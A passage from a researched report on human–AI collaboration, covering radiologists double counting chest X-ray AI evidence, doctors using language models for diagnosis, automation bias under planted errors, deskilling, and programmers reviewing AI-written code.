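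Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a finding. The radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that makes the odds 3 to 1. The AI reacts to the same shadow and also reports odds of 3 to 1. This adds no information, so the odds are still 3 to 1. A radiologist who takes the AI's opinion as independent multiplies 3 by 3 and gets 9 to 1. If the treatment's risks make it worthwhile only above 5 to 1, the radiologist treats a patient who should not be treated.

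That example assumes that b and d are both 1. The researchers estimated that b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so an average radiologist in the same position would end up at about 3.5 to 1 and would not treat. Giving the AI too little weight partly offsets the error of counting its evidence twice.

Underweighting the AI also can't explain why the radiologists got worse when the AI was unsure. A radiologist who underweights the AI but makes no other mistake adjusts their judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. Whenever this changes their decision, a perfect reasoner would have changed it too, so the AI's help can only improve their decisions. The radiologists must therefore have been making another mistake.

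Double counting can even move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist thinks an X-ray probably shows an opacity, and the AI gives a probability of 40%. That may be high for a patient chosen at random but low for patients whose X-rays look this suspicious, in which case it should reassure the radiologist. A radiologist who interprets the 40% without allowing for what they have already seen becomes more worried instead. This fits the data, in which radiologists on average raised their probabilities when the AI's were between 20% and 60%, while a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

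The researchers tested this by sorting the readings according to what double counting predicts. In 25% of them, the AI should help even a radiologist who double counts, and the gap between the radiologists' probability and the standard fell by 0.095. In 22.5%, double counting should move the radiologist's probability in the wrong direction, and the gap grew by 0.042. In the other 52%, double counting could lead to either result, and the gap grew by 0.032. Weighted by their share of the readings, these changes almost cancel out. The researchers estimate that a perfect reasoner with the same information would have narrowed the gap in every group, by about 0.08 on average, or about a third.

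The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. The radiologists' probabilities were not well calibrated, and when the researchers corrected for this, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, which made the two weights nearly equal. Much of the apparent neglect may therefore come from how people use a probability scale rather than from algorithm aversion. The model with double counting still fitted better than those without it. However, the researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis, and they chose the best-fitting of three models.

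### Which X-rays to give to the AI

If radiologists can't combine the AI's opinion with their own, a hospital might do better to use the two separately. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide the work for airspace opacity. Depending on the AI's probability, each case goes to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. In their calculation, a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing.

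If a missed opacity costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases. In most of these they should not see the AI's prediction, because they do better without it when the AI is unsure. The AI should decide the rest alone because, when it is confident that there is no opacity, its predictions are closer to the specialists' opinion than radiologists' judgments are, even when the radiologists see its prediction.

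This result depends on the mistakes radiologists make when they combine the evidence. If they combined it perfectly, they would work with the AI on most of the cases that need a human, and the AI would decide only 21% of cases alone if a miss cost $10,000. Training might therefore change the result, but the experiment did not test whether radiologists can learn to stop double counting.

The calculation also considers each finding separately, but a patient needs a reading of the whole X-ray, and an AI that is confident about the lungs may miss a broken rib. Radiologists who are sent only the difficult cases may also read them differently from the mixed cases in the experiment. No hospital has tested this exact division of labour, and CheXpert dates from 2019, so the best split for a newer AI could be quite different.

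### What happens as the AI improves

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study when an AI that keeps improving will help people who double-count the evidence they share with it.

They give an example of how valuable independent evidence can be. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient for unrelated reasons, it is 83%. But if both always react to the same features, it is still 6.5%.

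In their model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity, such as the amount of fluid around a lung, from a common pool of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI uses ten clues and the person knows six of them, λ is 0.6. Precision measures how closely a source pins down the answer (it is 1 divided by the variance of the errors). Let P be the precision of background knowledge, H that of the person's clues and A that of the AI's. The average squared errors are then:

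- person alone: 1/(P + H)
- AI alone: 1/(P + A)
- person with AI: 1/T + 2λA/T², where T = P + H + A

In the last formula, 1/T is the error the person would make if none of the clues overlapped. The other term is the error that overlap adds, both because the AI provides less new information and because the person counts the shared clues twice.

If P and H are both 1, the person alone has an average squared error of 0.5. With an overlap of 0.67, using an AI with A = 0.5 raises this error slightly, to 0.507. Using one with A = 0.9 lowers it to 0.488, while that AI alone would have an error of 0.526. With A = 1.3, the person using the AI has an error of 0.463, but the AI alone has 0.435. So this person should ignore the AI when A is 0.5, use it when A is 0.9, and let it decide when A is 1.3.

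How long each stage lasts depends on the overlap. The table gives the formulas' results for other overlaps, again with P and H equal to 1, so the AI is as well informed as the person when A is 1.

| Overlap (λ) | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | never | A below 2.56 | A above 2.56 |
| 0.45 | never | A below 1.55 | A above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | A below 0.68 | A from 0.68 to 1.10 | A above 1.10 |
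| 0.85 | A below 1 | never | A above 1 |

If the person already knows less than half of the AI's information, even a weak AI helps. When the overlap (λ) is very high, here above 0.75, there is no stage at which the two should work together. The overlap is probably high for chest X-rays, since the radiologist and the AI look at the same picture, but nobody has measured it.

Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as an AI gets better at using the same kinds of information, because people already know a fixed proportion of the clues it picks up. They conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse with the AI than the AI does alone, so in this model automation is the best choice only when people make mistakes in combining the evidence. The model leaves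 out the cost of the person's time.

Their conclusion assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that the penalty for an error grows with the square of its size. It also assumes that the overlap is fixed and above zero, and that the person never learns to allow for it. The person is assumed to know exactly how accurate the AI is, while the radiologists in the experiment may have underestimated the accuracy of theirs. Researchers can test predictions like these by comparing a weaker AI with a stronger one, as some have done in fact-checking.

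Most importantly, the AI must be able to improve enough to pass the threshold, and in the model it can only use the clues available to it. If λ is 0.45, the AI alone becomes the best choice when A passes 1.55. But if all the information in an X-ray adds up to an A of 1.2, no algorithm that sees only the X-ray can reach that threshold, and a radiologist who also knows the patient's history remains useful. If the AI can read the history too, it has more information to use and more information in common with the radiologist, and both changes favour automation.

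### Separate roles for radiologists and AI

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued in a *Radiology* editorial that hospitals should give radiologists and AI separate jobs. *RSNA's Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises the editorial. In an AI-first workflow, the software does the early work, such as collecting relevant information from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images. In a doctor-first workflow, the radiologist starts, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up. With case allocation, the AI handles some cases entirely, radiologists handle others, and they share the rest.

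Only case allocation follows directly from the experiment. The AI-first workflow avoids double counting if the software only gathers records, because the radiologist then receives new information rather than a second opinion on the same image. But RSNA also gives the example of a trauma centre that uses the AI-first workflow to review chest X-rays overnight. If the radiologist sees the AI's conclusions before reading those X-rays, this is close to the arrangement that brought no benefit in the experiment.

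*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a more specific version that Rajpurkar proposed in a talk. The AI reads the cases it is confident about, and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. Helping unsure clinicians makes sense, because they gained most from the AI's help in the experiment. But under this plan the AI can only show them its uncertain predictions, which made readings worse on average.

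Companies have begun to allocate cases between AI and radiologists. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), the company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for software that can report normal breast screens in 32 countries without a radiologist's review. The German screening data give some support to this practice, since radiologists there added very little on examinations the AI had tagged as normal.

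Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in the field because he co-founded a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. He and Topol call for pilot programmes in real clinics, openly published results and a new system for certifying clinical AI. Rajpurkar expects the discussion to change completely once an AI can handle the same range of tasks as a senior medical resident.

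Other radiologists want to keep a person involved in every reading. Warren Gefter and colleagues argued in *Radiology* in 2024 that the goal for chest X-rays should be a partnership between radiologists and AI rather than autonomous AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Is human-AI ‘symbiosis’ the path forward in chest radiography?*. The experiment gives reason not to assume that such a partnership will work, at least when the radiologist and the AI use the same image and the AI only shows its probabilities.

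*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review of 21 studies, found that AI performed most consistently as a supervised second reader or as a tool for sorting cases. It advises doctors not to rule out disease on an AI result alone. The reliability of a negative result depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. Suppose an AI detects 80% of cases of a disease and correctly clears 90% of healthy people. If 1% of patients have the disease, about one in 450 of those it clears is ill. If 15% have it, about one in 27 is. A hospital that lets an AI clear normal X-rays would therefore have to measure the AI's errors on its own patients, and an emergency department could not rely on results from a screening programme. The review's evidence is limited, as 18 of the studies used past cases and only one was a randomised trial.

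AuntMinnie's opinion piece *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* accepts that AI will probably become able to read images alone, but argues that regulation and accountability are not ready to protect patients when it fails. AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that in 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the US Food and Drug Administration to hold back on autonomous AI until products already on the market had proved safe under supervision. But good results under supervision can't show whether the AI would be safe alone, because a radiologist may have corrected its mistakes or added some of their own. To find out, hospitals would have to save the AI's answer before anyone reviews it, and later compare both the AI's answer and the radiologist's with what happened to the patient.

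## Doctors diagnosing with language models that score higher than they do

In the chest X-ray experiment, only the radiologists could use the patient's history. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read the history too, so the doctor and the AI work from the same facts. The models take a written description of a patient and reply with possible diagnoses, reasons and suggested tests.

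Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases described real patients and had never been published, so the AI could not have learned the answers in training. All the doctors could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. For each case the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and named up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

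The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 themselves, and its median score was 92%. After statistical adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't use it.

Doctors would have gained about 16 points by handing in GPT-4's own answers, but those who worked with GPT-4 gained only about two. Some may have read a good answer and rejected it, as the radiologists in London did with cancers that the AI had flagged. Others may never have obtained the good answer. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 and gave it the whole case, while the doctors had no training and could use the chatbot however they liked. A doctor who asked only about the side effects of one drug, for example, would not have seen the AI's diagnosis. We can't tell from the trial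 how much each explanation contributed, and only the first involves doctors misjudging an answer they had seen.

The 16-point gap is also uncertain, with a plausible range from 2 to 30, because GPT-4's score comes from only six cases, each answered three times. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the gap between doctors and the best AI on written cases like these is probably wider today.

### An AI that compares its answer with the doctor's

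Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to make sure doctors saw the AI's full answer. They tested 70 other doctors on the same six cases, with the same scoring, between December 2024 and January 2025. Their version of GPT-4 had standing instructions, so a doctor only had to paste in the case. The AI gave its own diagnoses and next steps, then a table showing where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The doctor could discuss the case with it before submitting a final answer.

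Some of the doctors saw the AI's opinion before answering. The others wrote their own answers, then saw the AI's opinion and decided whether to revise. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first averaged 75% before seeing it and 82% on their final answers.

The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of 89.5%. The difference between its score and that of the doctors using it was not statistically significant, but the AI's score comes from only 30 answers, so the trial can't show that the two were equally good. There was no sign that the doctors added anything to the AI's answers. The improvement on the earlier trial may also be partly due to these doctors having more experience with AI.

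For the doctors who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, Everett and colleagues looked separately at the score for the final diagnosis and next steps, which together were worth four points a case. After the doctors saw the AI's opinion, this score rose in 52 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12, by a total of 13. The advice therefore misled doctors in about 8% of cases but helped far more often, as one would expect when the AI is usually right.

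The AI's answers also shifted toward the doctors'. In the second group, doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the AI was instructed to disregard them at first. In a sample of 29 of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A second opinion that repeats the first can lead to the same double counting as in the chest X-ray experiment. Hospitals could avoid this by giving the AI only the facts of the case and comparing the two answers afterwards.

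One doctor caught a plain mistake by the AI, which had written that a patient had a fever. The doctor pointed out that the temperature in the case, 99.6 °F, was too low to count as one, and the AI agreed. The trial by Everett and colleagues contained too few errors of this kind to measure how often doctors catch them, and the researchers recommend studying how doctors react to such errors.

### Deliberately wrong advice

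*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan ran with 44 doctors in the summer of 2025. The doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to judge their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

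Doctors with unchanged advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. Doctors put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases in which the flawed group received sound advice. If that group did as well on those three as the other group, it put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Doctors who read the bad advice probably caught the errors less often than that, because the 62% includes doctors who never read it. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

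The trial shows that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the AI don't protect doctors from its errors. Every participant had the training and could use AI, so the trial can't show how much the training helped or whether the doctors would have been better off without AI. The advice in the flawed group was wrong in half the cases, so those doctors were more accurate than the AI they consulted. A doctor whose AI is wrong in one case in 20 would lose much less from believing it, and would have less reason to check.

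Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, then tested a remedy on 72 doctors with similar training. All of them could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model, but the researchers had put errors in the advice for three of the six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

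In this design, doctors rely largely on other AIs to detect errors and need to look harder only when the light is red. This is a sensible approach, but planted errors are an easy test of it. The researchers put the errors into one model's advice, so nothing would have led the other three to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT gets a case wrong without a planted error, the others may well make the same mistake, and the light would then be green for a wrong answer.

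### Errors that doctors make with or without the AI

When a doctor and an AI give the same wrong diagnosis, the doctor may have copied it or may have made the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) offers a way to estimate how often each happens. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with a simulated patient, using difficult cases. In 140 of the 260 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, it ran in the background without showing the doctor anything.

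The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the correct one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The diagnosis they put first was correct in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a smaller gain that could be due to chance.

When doctors could see the assistant, its main suggestion was wrong in 51 consultations, and in 29 of those (57%) the doctor's first diagnosis was the same wrong one. Automation bias probably doesn't explain all of these matches, because when the assistant was hidden, doctors still made the same mistake in 19 of the 47 consultations (40%) where its main suggestion was wrong. The 17-point difference is consistent with automation bias, but with so few cases it is not statistically significant.

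Subtracting the study's published totals gives a fuller picture of the doctors' first diagnoses:

| | Assistant visible | Assistant hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right: doctor also right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Assistant wrong: doctor right | 6 of 51 (12%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |
| Assistant wrong: doctor made the same mistake | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Assistant wrong: doctor made a different mistake | 16 of 51 (31%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |

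The catch rate was therefore about 12%. Doctors who could not see the assistant got such cases right more than twice as often. In 16 of the 51 cases, doctors avoided the assistant's mistake but made a different one. When the assistant suggested the right answer, doctors still failed to give it 18% of the time. With a 12% catch rate and an assistant that is right 64% of the time, they would have to do this less than 7% of the time to be right more often than the assistant's main suggestion.

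The 64% probably overstates the assistant's accuracy, because the assistant could rate more than one diagnosis as highly likely. The study found no clear difference between the doctors and the AI working alone. The doctors without the assistant also had no reference works, which makes the assistant look more useful than it would be in a normal clinic. The researchers' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

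Cusacovich and colleagues also report that the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points on the easiest. These figures are less informative than they look, because the researchers ranked the cases by how well the unaided doctors had done on them. Only a few doctors saw each case unaided, so some cases count as hard because those doctors were unlucky, and other doctors would have done better on them without help. Similarly, some cases count as easy because those doctors were lucky, and others would have done worse.

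### The argument for taking doctors out of the loop

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, which argues that human review of medical AI will soon do more harm than good. According to the summary in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the essay argues that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it will also be better than doctors and AI together, because doctors who try to correct its errors will spoil more answers than they improve. The essay predicts that autonomous AI could be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of clinical work by 2030.

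To show that AI is already ahead, the essay cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, though the doctors could not use colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Such restrictions exaggerate the AI's lead but can't account for all of it, since the doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues had their usual resources and were still far behind GPT-4.

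The essay's evidence about review comes mainly from pooled studies of people working with AI, which found that people tend to lower the accuracy of an AI that is better than they are. The essay attributes this to algorithm aversion, which is strongest among highly trained experts, and to the loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI. It also cites chess, where the best computers had overtaken even the best teams of humans and computers by 2017.

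The most relevant medical evidence comes from 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment, and then a doctor with access to its recommendations saw the patient. According to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026), the AI's recommendations were optimal in 77.1% of cases and the doctors' in 67.1%. The doctors would have done better by accepting all of the AI's recommendations, but this is evidence that they reviewed them badly only if they read them, and they may have been too busy to do so.

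According to Medical Economics, the essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated consultations. It also acknowledges that a few recent studies found doctors equal to or better than AI, for example on cases with unusual features, and that AI still behaves unpredictably when researchers deliberately try to trip it up. Another weakness it acknowledges is that much of medicine depends on physical procedures that no robot can yet do alone. Two of the four writers have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

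The American Medical Association, which represents doctors and so has a stake in the question, takes the opposite view. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that AI should assist doctors. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that "physicians have to be in the loop" and that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. The American College of Physicians says in its position statement that AI "should complement and not supplant the logic and decision making of physicians". Both statements are about what a doctor's role should be, and neither is evidence against the essay's claim that patients would fare worse if doctors kept that role.

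Whyte also argues that some of the studies offered as evidence were simulations and that some contradict the essay's conclusions, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji makes a stronger version of this objection, that doing better on a measurable step of care, such as naming the diagnosis, doesn't always make patients healthier. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI assistant improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the number of treatments that failed. That trial tested clinicians working with AI, so it counts against simple claims that AI assistance improves care at least as much as it counts against the essay.

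Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in health care, accepts that AI will often beat doctors when someone has already gathered the facts, and that doctors may then hinder it. The dispute in his *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) is about where those facts come from. He had cited an Oxford study in which AI did much worse when ordinary people described a case to it than when it read a written summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that those people were describing someone else's illness from a script, and that Google's AMIE system took better histories from actors than doctors did. If they are right, doctors no longer have a source of information that the AI lacks.

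According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who both worked on the trial by Goh and colleagues, argue that weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the result must remain a doctor's job however accurate AI becomes. A doctor can do all of that without second-guessing the AI's diagnosis.

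Reviewers can improve on even a very accurate AI if they correct some of its errors and change very few of its right answers to wrong ones, so the loss that the essay predicts is not inevitable. The doctors in the Madrid simulation appear to have changed too many right answers. Doctors who knew which kinds of case the AI tends to get wrong might do better.

### Combining diagnoses without a reviewer

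Doctors can contribute to a diagnosis without making the final decision. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) took more than 2,100 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online collection, and more than 40,000 diagnoses of those cases from medical professionals and five language models. They calculated how accurate different groups would have been if they had pooled their answers.

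Groups of only AI models beat 85% of the individual diagnosticians, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Groups of both people and AI models did better still. Adding one AI model to a group of people improved the group's accuracy, and so did adding people to a group of models. Mixed groups did better because people and models tended to make different mistakes, and when the models failed, a person often knew the answer.

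Doctors can improve on the diagnoses of an AI that is more accurate than they are. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and two doctors are each right half the time, all three err independently, and no two of them ever give the same wrong answer. The group accepts the AI's diagnosis unless both doctors agree on a different one. Because the doctors can agree only on the right answer, they never overturn a correct diagnosis. When the AI is wrong, both doctors are right a quarter of the time, so the group's accuracy is 70% plus a quarter of the remaining 30%, or 77.5%. As reviewers, the doctors have a catch rate of 25% and a wrongful-override rate of zero.

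This also explains why the benefit was greatest for open-ended questions. There are hundreds of ways to be wrong about a diagnosis, so two people who agree are probably right. Agreement is weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question, because everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

The study is compatible with the *JAMA* essay, which is about a single doctor who sees the AI's answer and may change it. In the study, people gave their diagnoses without seeing the AI's, and a calculation combined them, so neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion could affect the result. This takes more labour than having one doctor check an AI, because several people have to work through each case.

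Pooling the answers of doctors and AI helps more when they make different mistakes. In the Madrid simulation, doctors who could not see the AI still made the same mistake in 40% of the cases it got wrong, so pooling would have helped less there. The language models in the study are from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3. Stronger models leave fewer errors for people to correct, and the study can't show whether people would still know the right answer in the cases those models get wrong. It used only written cases and did not cover treatment.

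### Doctors who lose the skill they need for checking

Doctors can catch an AI's mistake only if they could have got the case right alone, and using AI may weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen.

Sánchez describes a Polish study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists did without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. If the two groups of patients were equally likely to have adenomas, the doctors had become about a fifth less likely to find them without AI.

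That assumption is questionable. The researchers compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the difference. Doctors who depend on the AI's marks might also look less carefully on days without them, and that effect might disappear sooner than a real loss of skill.

If diagnosis works the same way, reviewers will catch fewer of the AI's errors and spoil more of its correct answers. The reviewer in the earlier example, with the habits that Berger and colleagues measured, is right 85% of the time alone and checks an AI that is right 95% of the time. If that reviewer's unaided accuracy fell by a fifth, to about 67%, they would catch 54% of the AI's errors instead of 68%. They would also change 22% of its correct answers to wrong ones, up from 10%, because they would disagree with the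 AI more often when it is right. Accuracy after review would fall from 89% to 77%. A doctor who noticed the decline and deferred to the AI more would spoil fewer correct answers but catch even fewer errors.

Emanuel's essay uses loss of skill as a reason to take doctors out of the loop. But doctors who no longer diagnose would presumably lose the skill faster, and then nobody could take over when the AI fails or check whether a new version has become worse. Some hospitals may therefore want doctors to diagnose a share of cases without AI, even if those patients get a slightly less accurate diagnosis. The AI could check these cases afterwards, which would limit the harm and give the hospital a regular measure of its doctors' skill.

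## Programmers reviewing code written by AI

Programmers can check an AI's answer by running it, which doctors usually can't do. Programmers write tests that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A failed test can show within seconds that something is wrong, whereas a doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right.

A programmer learns much less from a passed test than from a failed one. If a function should return the larger of two numbers but always returns the second, it passes a test with 3 and 5 but fails one with 5 and 3. Real programs accept far too many inputs for anyone to test them all, and mistakes often survive in edge cases, which are unusual inputs such as an empty list. If an AI misunderstands a request, any tests it writes may contain the same misunderstanding, and its code will pass them.

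Software teams usually have a second person read the code. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, which shows the proposed changes and explains their purpose. A colleague reads it, comments on particular lines, and approves it or asks for revisions. The team then merges the approved changes into the program. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that code takes less effort to write with AI, but not necessarily less effort to review. A pull request can have a polished description and AI-written tests and still leave the reviewer unsure about edge cases.

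### Defects that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. They asked the agent to write a function, and its code appeared in an editor where they could read it, change it and run it on their own inputs. They could also ask the agent questions. Before submitting the code, they had to get it through automatic checks whose contents they could not see. The researchers warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

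The researchers decided in advance what the agent would produce. In every three tasks, its code was correct once, contained a defect that the checks missed once, and visibly failed the checks once, with a comment explaining the problem. After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, a catch rate of 39%. How often they did so depended heavily on the defect:

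| What the code should do | Silent defect | Fixed by |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in the same room | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class, without duplicates | Leaves people out of the second class they attend | 3 of 12 |
| Show each machine's current status | Uses the first reading in the log, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list, without duplicates | Keeps a person's first-listed request, not their earliest | 5 of 11 |
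| Merge labels that differ only in capital letters | Separates them again in the final sorting step | 6 of 12 |
| Add up each member's charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

In the billing task, the code had to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code also ignored refunds, so if a member paid $50 and got $50 back, it gave a total of $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, which the code handled correctly. To find the mistake, a participant had to think to test a refund or read the relevant line closely.

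The timetable defect came from one wrong symbol. The code merged two classes if the second started before *or at* the time the first ended, so classes from 9 to 10 and 10 to 11 became a single class from 9 to 11. Only one participant in 12 fixed it.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the agent's work beyond running the required checks, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. Participants found it much harder to notice the defect than to fix it. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they did not realise what the evidence meant. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26 of those. They fixed two more defects by other routes.

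The participants could not tell when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they had fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

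Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after they had seen their earlier results. They did not check more often in the second half, but their checks were better targeted. One participant had started to suspect traps in the questions. Programmers at work rarely get such prompt feedback, so their catch rate may be closer to 28%. But they also have more at stake, and some participants said that they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

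A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants fixed about four in ten silent defects, whether these came before or after the visible failure. If the effect is real, reviewers of an accurate AI will nearly always be in the less alert state, because long runs of correct work separate its failures.

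The sample was small, and most participants were not experts. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Each task involved a single function, but a real change can affect many files. People overseeing agents may also have to judge records of the agents' actions. Because the researchers planted the defects, the study can't show whether the AI or the person was the better programmer. They also did not report how often participants broke correct code, so there is no wrongful-override rate to compare with the share of defects participants fixed.

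### Rejecting code that is right

Some researchers have proposed that people review short assertions written by AI instead of reading all of its code. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true of a function's result, such as that a list contains no duplicates, and the computer raises an error if it is false. This approach works only if people can tell whether the assertions are right. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured both kinds of error.

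Researchers showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, ten functions, each with an AI-written assertion. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones. They were equally confident about both. One function returned the items that two lists had in common, and its assertion wrongly raised an error whenever an item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw that assertion noticed the mistake. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted who did better, and comments explaining the assertions did not improve the programmers' results overall.

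Half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong by design. If 950 of 1,000 were right and programmers judged them the same way, they would reject about 25 of the 50 wrong ones and about 250 of the right ones. Programmers who knew that the AI was usually right would presumably reject fewer of both.

A wrongful rejection may also do less harm in programming than in medicine. A programmer who rejects correct code has to write or request a replacement, which may well be correct too, so the rejection often wastes time without introducing an error. Rejecting faulty code also doesn't fix it, so the 49% is a detection rate and an upper limit on the catch rate.

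### Approvals that rise with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes in how people review AI code over several months. It used records from the code-sharing website GitHub, covering 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth (many reviews consist only of comments, with no verdict). The number of comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

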